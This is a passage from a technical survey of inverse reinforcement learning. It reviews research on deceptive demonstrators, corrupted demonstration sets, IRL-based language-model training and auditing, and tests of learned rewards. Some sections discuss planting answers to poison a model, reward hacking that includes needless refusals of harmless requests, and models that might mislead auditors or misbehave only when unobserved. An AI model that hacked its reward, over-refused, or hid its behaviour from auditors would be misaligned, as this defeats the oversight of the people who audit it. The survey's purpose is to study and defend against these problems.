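The observer must also have the right model of how the ranger acts, but it can be wrong about her motive. It assumes that she values randomness for its own sake, when she actually uses it to hide, and both motives lead to the same policy. The observer doesn't need to know the floor either, because the floor affects only the scale of the inferred rewards.

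A different kind of randomness would violate this premise. If the ranger goes north on two thirds of days and splits the rest evenly between east and south, her return is still 1.5, but the observer concludes that east and south are equally good. These patrols have lower entropy than the ones in the table but hide more of the ranking. So the theorem shows that maximising entropy is a bad way to hide a reward from this observer, but it doesn't apply to every form of randomisation.

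The last premise is that the observer knows how the environment works and knows the true occupancy measure, which takes unlimited data. With limited data, randomness does delay the observer's inference. With a floor of 1.5, the observer needs about 25 patrols before the difference between north and east reaches two standard errors. With a floor of 1.1, it needs about 1,000.

Chirra and colleagues also bound the observer's error after a limited number of runs. But the number of possible policies appears in the exponent, and their set includes all stochastic policies, so this number is infinite. As written, the bound guarantees nothing, so the evidence about limited data has to come from their experiments.

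### What a false impression costs

Their alternative is to show something false. The ranger still keeps her true return above a floor, but otherwise tries to spend her time in places that a ranger with her reward would normally avoid. The resulting policy is optimal for a weighted sum of the true reward and a misleading one. An observer that recovers this sum correctly explains the behaviour but still gets the wrong answer to the poacher's question.

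The floor limits how misleading the ranger can be. At the waterholes, her return is

$$2\,p_{\text{north}} + p_{\text{east}} = 1 + p_{\text{north}} - p_{\text{south}}$$

where each $p$ is the share of patrols that go to that waterhole. If she wants to do better than random patrols, she must go north more often than south, so she can never make the south look better than the north. She can make the east look best by going there most often, but then her return can't be higher than 1.5. Concealing the best waterhole therefore costs her at least half of what she gains from knowing where the animals are.

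In a larger environment, the ranger has more ways to mislead the observer, but she faces the same conflict because the observer learns from the visits that earn her return.

### How much the observers recovered

Chirra and colleagues tested these ideas in four kinds of simulated environment:

- Four Rooms, a grid divided by walls, in which some rooms are more valuable than others.
- Frozen Lake, a slippery grid with holes. An agent that falls into one stays there and loses 1 at every step.
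- A network defence task, in which an administrator switches between configurations of a computer network that are more or less easy to attack.
- Random MDPs with 28 to 40 states and randomly chosen rewards.

One observer applied maximum causal entropy IRL to the true occupancy measure. Another applied IQ-Learn, a related method that works well with little data, to only ten runs.

When the demonstrator used a randomised policy, ten runs were enough to infer a reward whose best policy earned almost the highest possible true return. This held in network defence, Frozen Lake and the random MDPs, even when the demonstrator's floor on return was very low. The misleading policies hid the true reward much better.

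The researchers also compared their method with a well-known alternative that adds noise while the agent learns its policy. The noise provides differential privacy, which guarantees that small differences in the reward are hard to detect in the result. This guarantee doesn't fit the problem very well, because a poacher doesn't need the exact value of each waterhole and may still learn where to go from a reward with slightly different numbers. Chirra and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Prakash and others in which adding more noise did not make the recovered reward worse.

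The next table shows the correlation between the true reward and the reward recovered by the observer that knew the true occupancy measure. Lower values mean more privacy. One of the two misleading versions measures distance from the best policy by comparing whole trajectories, and the other by comparing occupancy measures.

| Environment | Added noise | Misleading, trajectory-based | Misleading, occupancy-based |
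|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Four Rooms, 9 by 9 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Frozen Lake, 5 by 5 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.34 |

The trajectory-based version does about as well as noise in the random MDPs and slightly better in the other two environments. These are averages over five random seeds with no margin of error given, so the small differences may not mean much. The occupancy-based version leaks more than noise in all three environments, even though its designers chose occupancy measures because IRL tries to match them. A second measure, which allows for potential shaping, shows the same pattern, with the two leading methods tied at 0.58 in the random MDPs.

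The misleading method has a clearer advantage in controlling how much return the ranger gives up, because the ranger can set a minimum return in advance. Adding noise gave no direct way to set a minimum, and the return varied widely from run to run.

A separate experiment compared the misleading versions with randomisation, again using the observer that knew the true occupancy measure.

| Environment | Randomisation | Misleading, trajectory-based | Misleading, occupancy-based |
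|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Frozen Lake, 5 by 5 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Frozen Lake, 10 by 10 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Four Rooms, 9 by 9 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Four Rooms, 13 by 13 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Network defence | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.46 |

Chirra and colleagues write that their method consistently outperforms randomisation, but in network defence (the last row), randomisation had the lowest correlation of the three. The trajectory-based version's figure for random MDPs is also nearly twice as high as in the comparison with noise, so the results depend a good deal on the settings.

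The low correlations for randomisation seem to conflict with the theorem, under which this observer should recover the full ranking. The observer's algorithm may never have reached the exact match that the theorem requires. Or the inferred ranking may have been right despite the low correlations, since two rewards can rank policies the same way and still differ in most of their numbers. The ten-run experiment supports the second explanation for network defence, because there the inferred reward led to a nearly optimal policy.

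### Observers that expect deception

The observers described so far inferred rewards as if the behaviour were not deceptive. Chirra and colleagues also tested two that were designed to account for deception. Both grouped the agent's visits into clusters, assuming that some clusters would contain the valuable places and others the misleading ones. Each then inferred a reward from a single cluster, which one observer picked at random and the other picked for having the most visits.

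Both observers did worse than plain IRL. The researchers conclude that rewards are hard to recover from deceptive demonstrations and that plain IRL is the observer's best strategy. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second goes too far, because they tested each observer in only two environments and neither observer took into account what the ranger was trying to do. An observer that modelled her as trying to meet a floor while giving a false impression might do better. Sorting is also more promising when some of the runs are honest, whereas this ranger mixes valuable and misleading places throughout.

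The ranger can still be easy to predict when her reward is private. The misleading method produces deterministic policies, so a poacher who only wants to avoid her can learn her route without inferring her reward. The researchers acknowledge this and test two variants with more random actions. Both kept the reward about as private, though one sometimes fell slightly below the floor.

### Decoys that cost almost nothing

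In *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025) report deception that sacrifices far less reward than the waterhole example would suggest. They simulated a network of five agents, one or two of which do real work while the rest are decoys. At any time, an agent is normal, targeted, exploited or breached, and it can wait, defend itself or reset. A real agent earns a reward of 10 per step, minus penalties such as 4 for being breached or 20 for resetting. For decoys, all these amounts are 1 per cent as large.

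The observer watches 500 runs of 500 steps, infers a reward for the whole system, and scores each agent's importance with a fixed formula based on the inferred rewards. It then attacks the agent with the highest score. The system tries to lead it to one of three kinds of false conclusion:

- In diversionary deception, any wrong answer will do.
- In targeted deception, the observer should pick a particular decoy.
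- In equivocal deception, the observer should find the real agent and a particular decoy equally plausible.

In each case, the system maximises its return plus a weighted deception term. The observer used Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm, maximum entropy IRL, or a version of maximum entropy IRL with a deep neural network. All three start from the demonstrator's feature expectation, so, as Kim and colleagues point out, a system that changes how often it visits different states can influence what all three infer. On average over 100 runs, diversionary and targeted deception put at least one decoy ahead of the real agent with every algorithm when the deception weight was high enough.

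The table gives results for deep inference with one real agent. The weights aren't comparable between rows, because the deception terms differ.

| Deception | Weight | Runs in which the observer picked the real agent | Return, as a share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversionary | 0.4 | 0 of 100 | 98.04% |
| Targeted | 0.02 | 0 of 100 | 99.95% |
| Equivocal | 50 | 36 of 100 | 99.99% |

Without deception, the observer was right in 99 or 100 runs out of 100. In the targeted case, it picked the intended decoy every time.

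Putting more weight on deception didn't always mislead the observer more. In the diversionary case, the observer was right in all 100 runs at each weight up to 0.3 and in none at 0.4 or 0.5. At 0.9, it was right in 42 runs, about twice as many as expected from guessing among the five agents. This doesn't fit Kim and colleagues' description of the agents as indistinguishable at high weights. A likely reason for the observer's improvement is that the diversionary term rewards any departure from the honest visit counts, whatever its direction, and a larger departure isn't necessarily more misleading.

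The equivocal results were also uneven. The observer should have been equally likely to choose either agent, but it picked the real one in 19 to 58 runs, depending on the weight.

The experiment shows that a system can deceive an observer while losing little reward if some of its parts look important but aren't. At the basic rate, the real agent earns 10 per step and the four decoys together earn 0.4, less than 4 per cent of the total. The system can therefore use the decoys to change the observer's statistics while the real agent carries on almost as before. The experiment provides little evidence about systems in which every part has real work to do. The ranger, for example, has no such decoys, because a day at the south waterhole is a day away from the animals in the north.

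The bounds that Kim and colleagues prove apply more widely but guarantee much less. With two real agents, their theorem for diversionary deception guarantees 80 per cent of the optimal return up to a weight of about 0.24. At a weight of 0.4, where the observer was never right, it guarantees only about 67 per cent, although the actual return was 99.07 per cent.

The observer in these experiments also never found out whether its attack had hit the real agent. With that feedback, an observer that was wrong in all 100 runs could have learned to rule out its first choice, which would have raised its chance of guessing correctly from one in five to one in four. Targeted deception would be even easier to detect, because the same decoy ranks first every time.

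### A single journey

*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) studies deception over a single run. An agent travels to one of several possible destinations, each with its own reward function. The observer knows the list and has to work out which destination is real before the journey ends. This is much easier than general IRL in that the observer has only a few rewards to choose from, but harder in that it has so little data.

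They tested two ways for an agent to hide its destination. In the ambiguity model, the agent takes actions that suit several destinations at once. In the irrationality model, it mixes sensible actions with ones that suit none of them. Both lowered the probability that a simple recognition algorithm gave to the real destination, though it rose as the agent got closer. The irrationality model was more deceptive, but with a strong setting some of its paths were more than four times as long as the direct route.

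Liu and colleagues then replaced the algorithm with 69 people recruited online. They told participants that the agent might try to hide its destination, and showed each person 38 partly completed journeys on maps with three or five destinations. After a quarter of the journey, people did little better than chance, even when the agent was honest. Later, they generally identified the real destination less reliably when the agent was deceptive, and the effect was stronger with five destinations than with three. With three destinations and three quarters of the path visible, however, people did better against the ambiguity model than against the honest agent, by less than 3 percentage points.

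The participants also misread honest agents. Early in a journey, they tended to favour a wrong destination even when the agent was heading straight for the right one, presumably because they expected a trick. So suspicion can lead to mistakes when an observer doesn't know whether it is being deceived. The study can't show how large this effect is, because every participant received the warning. The participants had little incentive to get the answers right, and all the tasks involved finding a path on a map.

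*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains* (Lewis and Miller, 2023) reports that the ambiguity model works poorly when the agent has to learn about its environment by trial and error. An improved version had a path cost 1.1 times that of the shortest path to its goal, compared with 1.6 times for the original. The paper also tested both versions against opponents, including some that acted against the agent, and found situations in which ambiguity was counterproductive.

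This kind of deception can delay the observer, but it can't keep a destination secret for long. Chirra and colleagues point out that every run ends at the destination, so an observer who sees several complete runs can identify it from where they stop.

### Observers that learn from their mistakes

In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the same agent and observer meet 400 times. The observer is a neural network that receives the first 40 to 60 per cent of each path and predicts which of five destinations is the true one. After each path is complete, it receives the full path and the true destination, and updates its model. The observer doesn't infer a reward, so the results apply only indirectly to IRL.

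The ambiguity model did well at first, because the observer had trained only on honest, direct paths. But the agent kept taking much the same deceptive route, and by the last journey the observer had learned where it led and recognised the destination early. The improved version from 2023 also lost its effect. So did an agent that adjusted its behaviour after every journey, because it was always reacting to an outdated version of the observer.

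Cao and colleagues propose an agent that also adjusts its starting strategy every few journeys, based on how the observer has changed. Over the 400 journeys, the observer assigned a lower probability to this agent's true destination than to any other agent's, though this agent's paths were slightly longer. The researchers then had simulated pirates chase each agent towards the destination the observer considered most likely. The pirates caught every type of agent more often as the observer gained experience, but the capture rate rose most slowly for the new agent.

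In their theory, this success comes from a term in the update that accounts for the observer's future learning. But the program they ran uses an approximation that leaves out second-order terms, so the experiments don't test this explanation directly.

The agent also had the unusual advantage of being told, after each journey, what probability the observer had assigned to every destination. Poachers wouldn't tell a ranger what they had concluded from her last patrol, and without that information she would find it much harder to keep misleading them.

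The observer also had an advantage, since it learned the true destination each time. Unlike further demonstrations, this information is outside the deceiver's control. The observer can use it to learn which paths tend to lead to which destinations, without assuming that the agent is honest or even sensible. A deceptive path is as useful for this as an honest one if the agent keeps using it. A poacher gets similar information whenever he goes to a waterhole that the patrols seem to favour and finds no animals there.

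## Corrupted demonstration sets and learned rewards for language models

The deceptive demonstrators in the previous section controlled everything that the observer saw. Many learners instead have runs from many sources, only some of them bad. A few drivers may have been drunk, a sensor may have failed, or somebody may have added recordings to steer the result. The matched statistic is an average over runs, so we can calculate the effect of a corrupted share $c$:

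$$\hat\mu = (1-c)\,\mu_{\text{good}} + c\,\mu_{\text{bad}} = \mu_{\text{good}} + c\,(\mu_{\text{bad}} - \mu_{\text{good}})$$

### How far a few bad runs move the result

Suppose the learner registers all the cells in the five-cell world, the good runs go right, and the bad runs follow the mirror-image policy. If 10 per cent of the runs are bad, a policy that matches the average has a return of $0.9 \times 6.20 - 0.1 \times 6.20 = 4.96$. If half are bad, the visits are symmetric and the learner has no reason to prefer either side. If more than half are bad, the learned preference reverses.

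The return of the matching policy falls linearly, but the learned reward can fail suddenly. In the next table, a maximum causal entropy learner with one feature per cell matches the average exactly, and another agent then optimises the learned reward.

| Share of bad runs | Return of the matching policy | Return of the optimising agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.96 | 6.20 |
| 20% | 3.72 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 0 | 0, if it goes left and right equally often from the centre |
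| 80% | −3.72 | −1.33 |
| 90% | −4.96 | −6.20 |

When 10 per cent of the runs are bad, going right is still best under the learned reward, so the bad runs don't harm an agent that optimises it. At 20 per cent, an agent that starts in cell 1 or 2 stays on the left forever. A good run passes through cell 2 at most once, while a bad run returns to it every second step, so the bad runs make up three quarters of the discounted moves out of cell 2 despite being only a fifth of the runs. This suggests that planted runs have the most influence where good demonstrators rarely go, but one small world can't show how common the problem is in real data.

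These bad runs are physically possible, which limits how far they can move the average, but forged records have no such limit. If a feature lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$, no real run can have a discounted total above 10, but one forged total of 1,000 among 100 runs raises the average by about 10.

### Estimators that tolerate bad runs

The median of means is one alternative to the plain average. It splits the data into groups, averages each group, and takes the median of the averages. Suppose at most 10 of 100 runs are bad and the learner makes 25 groups of four. At most 10 groups then contain a bad run, so at least 15 are clean, and the median lies within the range of the clean averages, whatever the forged numbers are. However, the estimate is noisier, and the designer has to assume a limit on the number of bad runs.

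*Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (2022) applies this kind of statistics to learning from demonstrations. Huber's classic contamination model draws each data point independently, from the true distribution with probability $1-\epsilon$ and from some other distribution with probability $\epsilon$. The steps of a demonstration aren't independent, so the paper uses a broader definition that allows arbitrary corruption of part of the dataset. However, its method learns a policy without inferring a reward.

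Robust estimators can also discard genuine information. The demonstrator in the earlier example picked the quiet room in 30 per cent of runs, so the median of the quiet feature over all runs is 0. A learner that matched medians would infer that the demonstrator never wants quiet. It is impossible to tell from the data alone whether an unusual minority of runs is corrupt or genuine.

Research on poisoning mostly concerns other kinds of data. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies attackers who change the rewards in a dataset that already contains them. One common attack flips the sign of each reward with probability $p$. This changes a reward $r$ to $(1-2p)\,r$ on average, so flipping fewer than half only shrinks the average rewards, much as in the symmetric example above. The paper finds no strong guarantee for this attack and notes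 that it treats all state-action pairs equally, although some matter more.

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) certifies how much damage an attacker can do to a learner that updates on a stream of data. In one of its tests, the learner infers a reward from people's helpfulness scores for a language model's answers. Neither paper examines an attacker who plants demonstrations to make IRL infer a wrong reward of the attacker's choice, and this problem seems to have received little direct study.

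### Choosing runs in order to teach

A supplier of demonstrations can also influence the learner by choosing which genuine runs to pass on. If the supplier passes on only the runs in which the demonstrator chose the quiet room, the feature expectation changes from (5, 3) to (0, 10).

Selection can also help the learner. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human who knows the true reward and a robot that doesn't. Both players receive the human's reward, so the human gains by teaching. In the paper's simplest example, the human makes paperclips and staples first, and then the robot does. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple $1-\theta$, and only the human knows $\theta$. The human can make two of one item or one of each, and the robot can make 90 of one item or 50 of each.

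Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so that staples are slightly better. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this behaviour can infer only that $\theta$ is below 0.5, so it uses the average of 0.25 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot infers that she values both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her own items are then worth 1, so she loses 0.02 on them but gains 4.1 from the robot's. Making one of each is her best choice whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas a human who ignores the robot makes one of each only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

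For larger problems, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues choose a demonstration $\tau$ by an approximate rule:

$$\tau = \arg\max_\tau\ \Big[\theta \cdot \phi(\tau) - \eta\,\|\phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\|^2\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the vector of true weights, $\phi(\tau)$ is the run's feature total, and $\phi_\theta$ is the feature expectation that the robot associates with the true reward. The first term is the run's return. The second penalises runs whose features would lead the robot to infer a different reward, and $\eta$ sets the balance between the two terms.

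They tested this rule in a grid world with 500 random reward functions and either 3 or 10 features. A simulated human demonstrated first, and then a robot using maximum entropy IRL acted from a random starting place. In their example, the ordinary expert goes straight to the best place and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the grid, while the instructive demonstration visits both areas of high reward. With instructive demonstrations, the robot's policy lost less return and the learned rewards were closer to the true ones. The differences were significant ($p < 0.0001$) on all three of the study's measures. The robot did best when it assumed the human would make some mistakes, because a robot that assumes perfect behaviour can't distinguish between the many rewards that share an optimal run.

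The demonstrations came from a program that knew which algorithm the robot used, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would teach. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) solve larger versions of the game, where the human again teaches and the robot interprets her actions as teaching.

A hostile supplier could use the same rule by replacing $\phi_\theta$ with the feature expectation of a false reward. The chosen run would then teach the false reward as efficiently as the grid allows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues didn't test this, but the robot in their experiment could not have distinguished a hostile supplier from an honest one.

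### Text generation as a decision process

Training language models is now a major use of learning from demonstrations. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as an MDP without a reward. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the transition adds that token to the text. The transitions are known and deterministic, so the courier's problem with floods can't arise. Because the state contains all the earlier text, matching visit counts would also preserve order and memory within a response.

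However, exact matching is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ continuations of 20 tokens. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to give a high probability to each token in the demonstrations. This is behavioural cloning, which Sun and van der Schaar treat, like IRL, as a way to match the demonstrator's distribution of behaviour.

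*Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions and without discounting, fine-tuning on tokens is equivalent to a reduced form of the objective in IQ-Learn, the IRL method that one of the observers in the previous section used. The fine-tuned model therefore contains an implicit reward:

$$\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) = R(s_t, a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The last two terms are potential shaping, so log-probability ranks answers to the same prompt in the same order as the implicit reward. The ranking is again a record of habits, and we can't tell from it why some answers are more common than others.

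Suppose a share $c$ of the demonstrated answers to a prompt are planted copies of a bad answer and the rest are copies of a good one. The good answer's advantage is then $\ln((1-c)/c)$, which becomes negative when $c$ passes one half. On a rare topic, a few planted examples could be more than half of the relevant data. A real network also generalises between prompts, so this calculation shows only where the risk would be greatest.

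Other methods learn the reward separately from the policy. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns a reward that distinguishes an expert's written reasoning from the model's own, and trains the model to increase it. The reward can apply to every token or only to the last one, and dividing by the number of tokens makes long and short reasoning comparable. *rePIRL* (2026) also infers a reward for each token. According to the paper, an explicit reward is useful because developers can combine it with other rewards to teach new abilities or to handle questions on which the expert does badly.

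### A reward from eight measurements

Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, match whole responses on just eight numbers. These are another language model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the proportions of several topics, and the length. Their method, PARED, works like GAIL, but its discriminator is a logistic regression on the eight numbers, their squares and their products, so researchers can see how each number affects the reward.

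They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on answers that GPT-5.1 had written for adults or for children. Another language model then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. The table shows how often the trained model won, excluding ties. "Direct reward" means optimising the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the model to prefer the demonstrations to its own saved answers.

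| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Direct reward | 72.4% | – |
| Fine-tuning, then direct reward | 73.8% | – |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% | – |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |

After fine-tuning, maximising the two scores directly made the model worse, but making all eight numbers resemble those of the demonstrations improved it. The demonstrations therefore contained useful information that fine-tuning had not extracted. The advantage of matching over DPO is less certain, because the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap slightly.

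The win rates measure the policy, and a separate test of the reward gave weaker results. The researchers trained discriminators to tell GPT-5.1's answers from those of a different model, GPT-OSS-20B. Given one answer of each kind, the discriminator scored the demonstration higher 83 per cent of the time for adults and 91 per cent for children. But when it picked the best of 16 answers from GPT-OSS-20B, its choice beat a random one in only 58 per cent of comparisons. Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 answers were too similar for selection to help much. Recognising another author's style is also easier than judging which of one author's answers is best.

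Like any short feature list, PARED's can also miss differences between answers. A false answer and a true one can have the same length and topics, and the discriminator can tell them apart only if the model that supplies the helpfulness score detects the error. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that a short list of named features doesn't prevent a model from exploiting the reward, and they identify a shortcut based on length.

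### Inferring a trained model's objective

Auditors can also apply IRL to language models. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model fitted to people's judgements scores the language model's outputs. Auditors can treat the trained language model as the demonstrator and try to recover the reward that shaped it. The true reward here is the one the developers used in training, which may not be what they wanted.

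Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two very small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to be less toxic. They then used max-margin IRL to find a reward that scores the models' non-toxic outputs after this training above their toxic outputs before it. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, inferred a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. They assumed that the reward is a linear function of features from the model's internal representation of the text.

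Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, give the learner one response from the trained model and several from the original, and train a reward network to pick out the trained model's response. The underlying formula is

$$R(x,\tau) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_E(\tau \mid x)}{\pi_0(\tau \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $\tau$ the response, $\pi_E$ the trained model, $\pi_0$ the original, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty that kept the two close during training. A response has a high reward if training made it more common. The term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so the formula can compare responses to the same prompt but not to different ones.

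| Audit | Model | Test of the inferred reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Pythia 70M | Classify sentences as toxic or not | 84.2% |
| | Pythia 410M | Same | 88.5% |
| Bou and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Prefer the detoxified model's output to the original's | 77.3% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | Same, for a model trained to be helpful | 72.9% |
| Beigi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, five reward models | Agree with the true reward on which response is better | 83.8–87.8% |

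Guessing would be right half the time in each test, but the figures aren't comparable. Only the figure in the last row comes from directly comparing the inferred reward with the one used in training. Joselowitz and colleagues measured how well the inferred reward classifies text as toxic, and a reward can do that well while differing from the original. Eight of their inferred rewards for the smaller model performed about equally well but gave quite different scores to the same kinds of sentence. A perfect score is probably impossible in Bou and colleagues' test, because the original model's output is often harmless too.

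All three groups also trained a new model on the inferred reward. In the study by Joselowitz and colleagues, the 70M model's probability of toxic output fell from 12.4 per cent to 6.2 per cent under the inferred reward and to 6.7 per cent under the original. For the 410M model, the original reward had almost no effect (23.7 to 22.2 per cent), so the similar result under the inferred reward is weak evidence about the quality of the inferred reward. Beigi and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the retrained models' answers with those of the models they had audited. The retrained models won 45.8 to 49.2 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean equal quality.

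Results from Bou and colleagues, who updated their distribution over rewards in five rounds of data, suggest that stopping early is risky. A model trained on the reward from the first round avoided toxicity by producing broken fragments such as "Edit. And", while rewards from later rounds led to fluent text. The distribution also became much narrower than with a single round of inference, but accuracy at telling the two models' outputs apart stayed at about 75 to 76 per cent. A narrow distribution means there is little uncertainty under the learner's assumptions, and consistently misleading outputs could narrow it just as much around a wrong reward.

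Their distribution was more useful for finding unfamiliar inputs. The researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and checked whether the learner's uncertainty was higher for the resulting outputs. It was higher in 86 to 88 per cent of random pairs of one output with the keywords and one without, while a toxicity classifier did little better than chance.

Beigi and colleagues also looked for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward by exploiting flaws in the reward model, such as by padding answers or refusing needlessly. They split the inferred reward into thousands of features and found those that were unusually strong in known cases of hacking. Training against these features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent. The method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so it is of limited use against kinds of hacking that nobody has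 noticed.

### Models with a reason to mislead

None of these three audits tested a model that had a reason to mislead the auditor. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines a signal as deceptive if it gives the receiver a false belief and the receiver's response benefits the sender. This definition does not assume that a model has intentions. The detoxified models gained nothing from the auditor's conclusions. The models in the reward hacking study had learned to exploit a reward model, but nobody had trained them to hide this from the people who later examined their outputs.

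The experiments show that auditors can recover much of a known, fairly simple training objective from models of up to eight billion parameters, if they can also sample from the model as it was before training. The experiments do not cover models that behave differently during an audit, but the cashier example suggests that the auditor would then recover a reward for the behaviour shown during the audit.

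A second concern is that averages hide an audited model's rare misbehaviour, because a small share of corrupted examples barely changes them. The same property protects a learner from a few bad demonstrations. Beigi and colleagues found that accuracy improved substantially up to about 50,000 pairs of responses. A sample of that size would contain about five cases of misbehaviour if the model misbehaved on one prompt in 10,000, and none if it misbehaved only when it could tell that nobody was auditing it.

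## Testing a learned reward before relying on it

A learned reward can be wrong in any of the ways described so far even when the match is perfect. Anyone deciding whether to use it can run a series of checks. The first need only the demonstrations, the learner's policy and a model of the environment, while the later ones need new evidence from the demonstrator or a second reward for comparison.

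### Search for the worst matching policy

The first check looks for a harmful policy that would pass the learner's own test. The tester picks a state of concern $s_{\text{bad}}$, such as a collision, and computes how often a policy could visit it while still matching the demonstrations:

$$\max_{\rho \ge 0}\ \sum_a \rho(s_{\text{bad}},a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,\phi(s) = \hat\mu_E$$

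and to the flow constraints on visit counts. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, describe the set of possible occupancy measures as a polytope, a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners, on which the return is a linear function. The number of visits to one state is linear too, so a linear program finds the exact worst case.

In the five-cell world, the demonstrator makes 0.20 discounted visits to cell 1, the worst cell. The search gives these results:

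| Visit counts that must match | Most visits to cell 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 4.31 |
| Cell 3 | 4.31 |
| Cells 3 and 5, each to within 0.1 | 0.32 |
| Cells 3 and 5, exactly | 0.20 |

Matching only the central cell gives no protection, because the policy that visits cell 1 most often happens to match the central cell too. Matching cell 5 as well removes the problem, although the teaching risk that Haug and colleagues define is still 0.77.

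The search finds the worst policy that still satisfies the matching criterion, which may be worse than the policy the learner actually reaches. For example, a maximum causal entropy learner that matches only the central cell makes 2.26 visits to cell 1, about halfway between the demonstrator's count and the worst case. If the tester has the learner's final policy, it's easier to count that policy's visits directly. The search is more useful before training, or when a later training run might end at a different matching policy.

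This check works only if a person names the state of concern and the transition probabilities are correct. It can't find harm that the model leaves out, such as giving the wrong treatment to patients whose blood pressure nobody recorded. In a large environment, the tester can instead train an agent to visit the bad state and penalise the agent for any mismatch. If this training produces a harmful policy, the problem is real, but failing to find one doesn't rule the problem out, because the training may have failed.

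### Compare whole runs

Visit counts contain little information about order, memory or spread, so the second check compares complete runs of the learner's policy with complete demonstrations. Useful comparisons include:

- how often one event comes before another, such as whether the nurse washes between patients
- the worst 5 or 10 per cent of runs, and the longest series of bad actions in a row
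- the spread of event totals across runs, as well as their average
- behaviour in each context separately, including contexts that the learner doesn't register.

The last comparison would expose the policy that copies the doctors' treatment frequencies, provided the tester measures blood pressure in a small separate sample.

Large differences from the demonstrator's behaviour show up quickly. The demonstrator always gives exactly three doses, but the memoryless pump does so in only 10 per cent of runs, so a single run has a 90 per cent chance of revealing the difference. Rare failures take many more runs to find. If a policy does something disastrous in one run out of 100, the tester needs about 300 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

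The tester should write down which comparisons to make before looking at the runs, because about one in 20 unrelated comparisons will look suspicious by chance at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

The main requirement is a simulator or a safe way to run the policy in reality. Even a perfect result is evidence only about the policy, because the wrong rewards 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 lead to the same runs in the original five cells.

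### Try the policy against every plausible reward

If many rewards fit the demonstrations, the tester can ask how much the policy would lose under each of them. Bayesian IRL makes this possible by giving every reward a probability, called its posterior probability. It starts from a prior probability $P(R)$ and multiplies it by the probability of the demonstrated actions if the demonstrator were Boltzmann-rational:

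$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(R) \prod_{(s,a) \in D} \frac{e^{\beta Q_R^*(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q_R^*(s,b)}}$$

where $D$ is the set of demonstrated state-action pairs and $\beta$ is the demonstrator's assumed consistency.

*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) uses this distribution to bound how far a policy falls short of the best one.

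1. Draw many rewards from the posterior with a random walk that visits each reward in proportion to its probability. Scale each one so that the absolute values of its weights sum to 1, because otherwise the loss could be any size.
2. For each reward, subtract the policy's return from the best possible return. This is the policy's loss if that reward is the true one.
3. Sort the losses and read off one near the top. With 1,000 samples, the 961st smallest is a 95 per cent confidence bound on the loss that 95 per cent of plausible rewards stay below.

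The last step treats the samples as independent. Successive steps of a random walk resemble each other, so the real confidence can be lower.

Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random 9-by-9 grids with optimal demonstrators. They compared it with a bound that Syed and Schapire derived for feature matching.

| Demonstrations | Bayesian bound on the loss | Syed and Schapire's bound |
|---|---|---|
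| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 |

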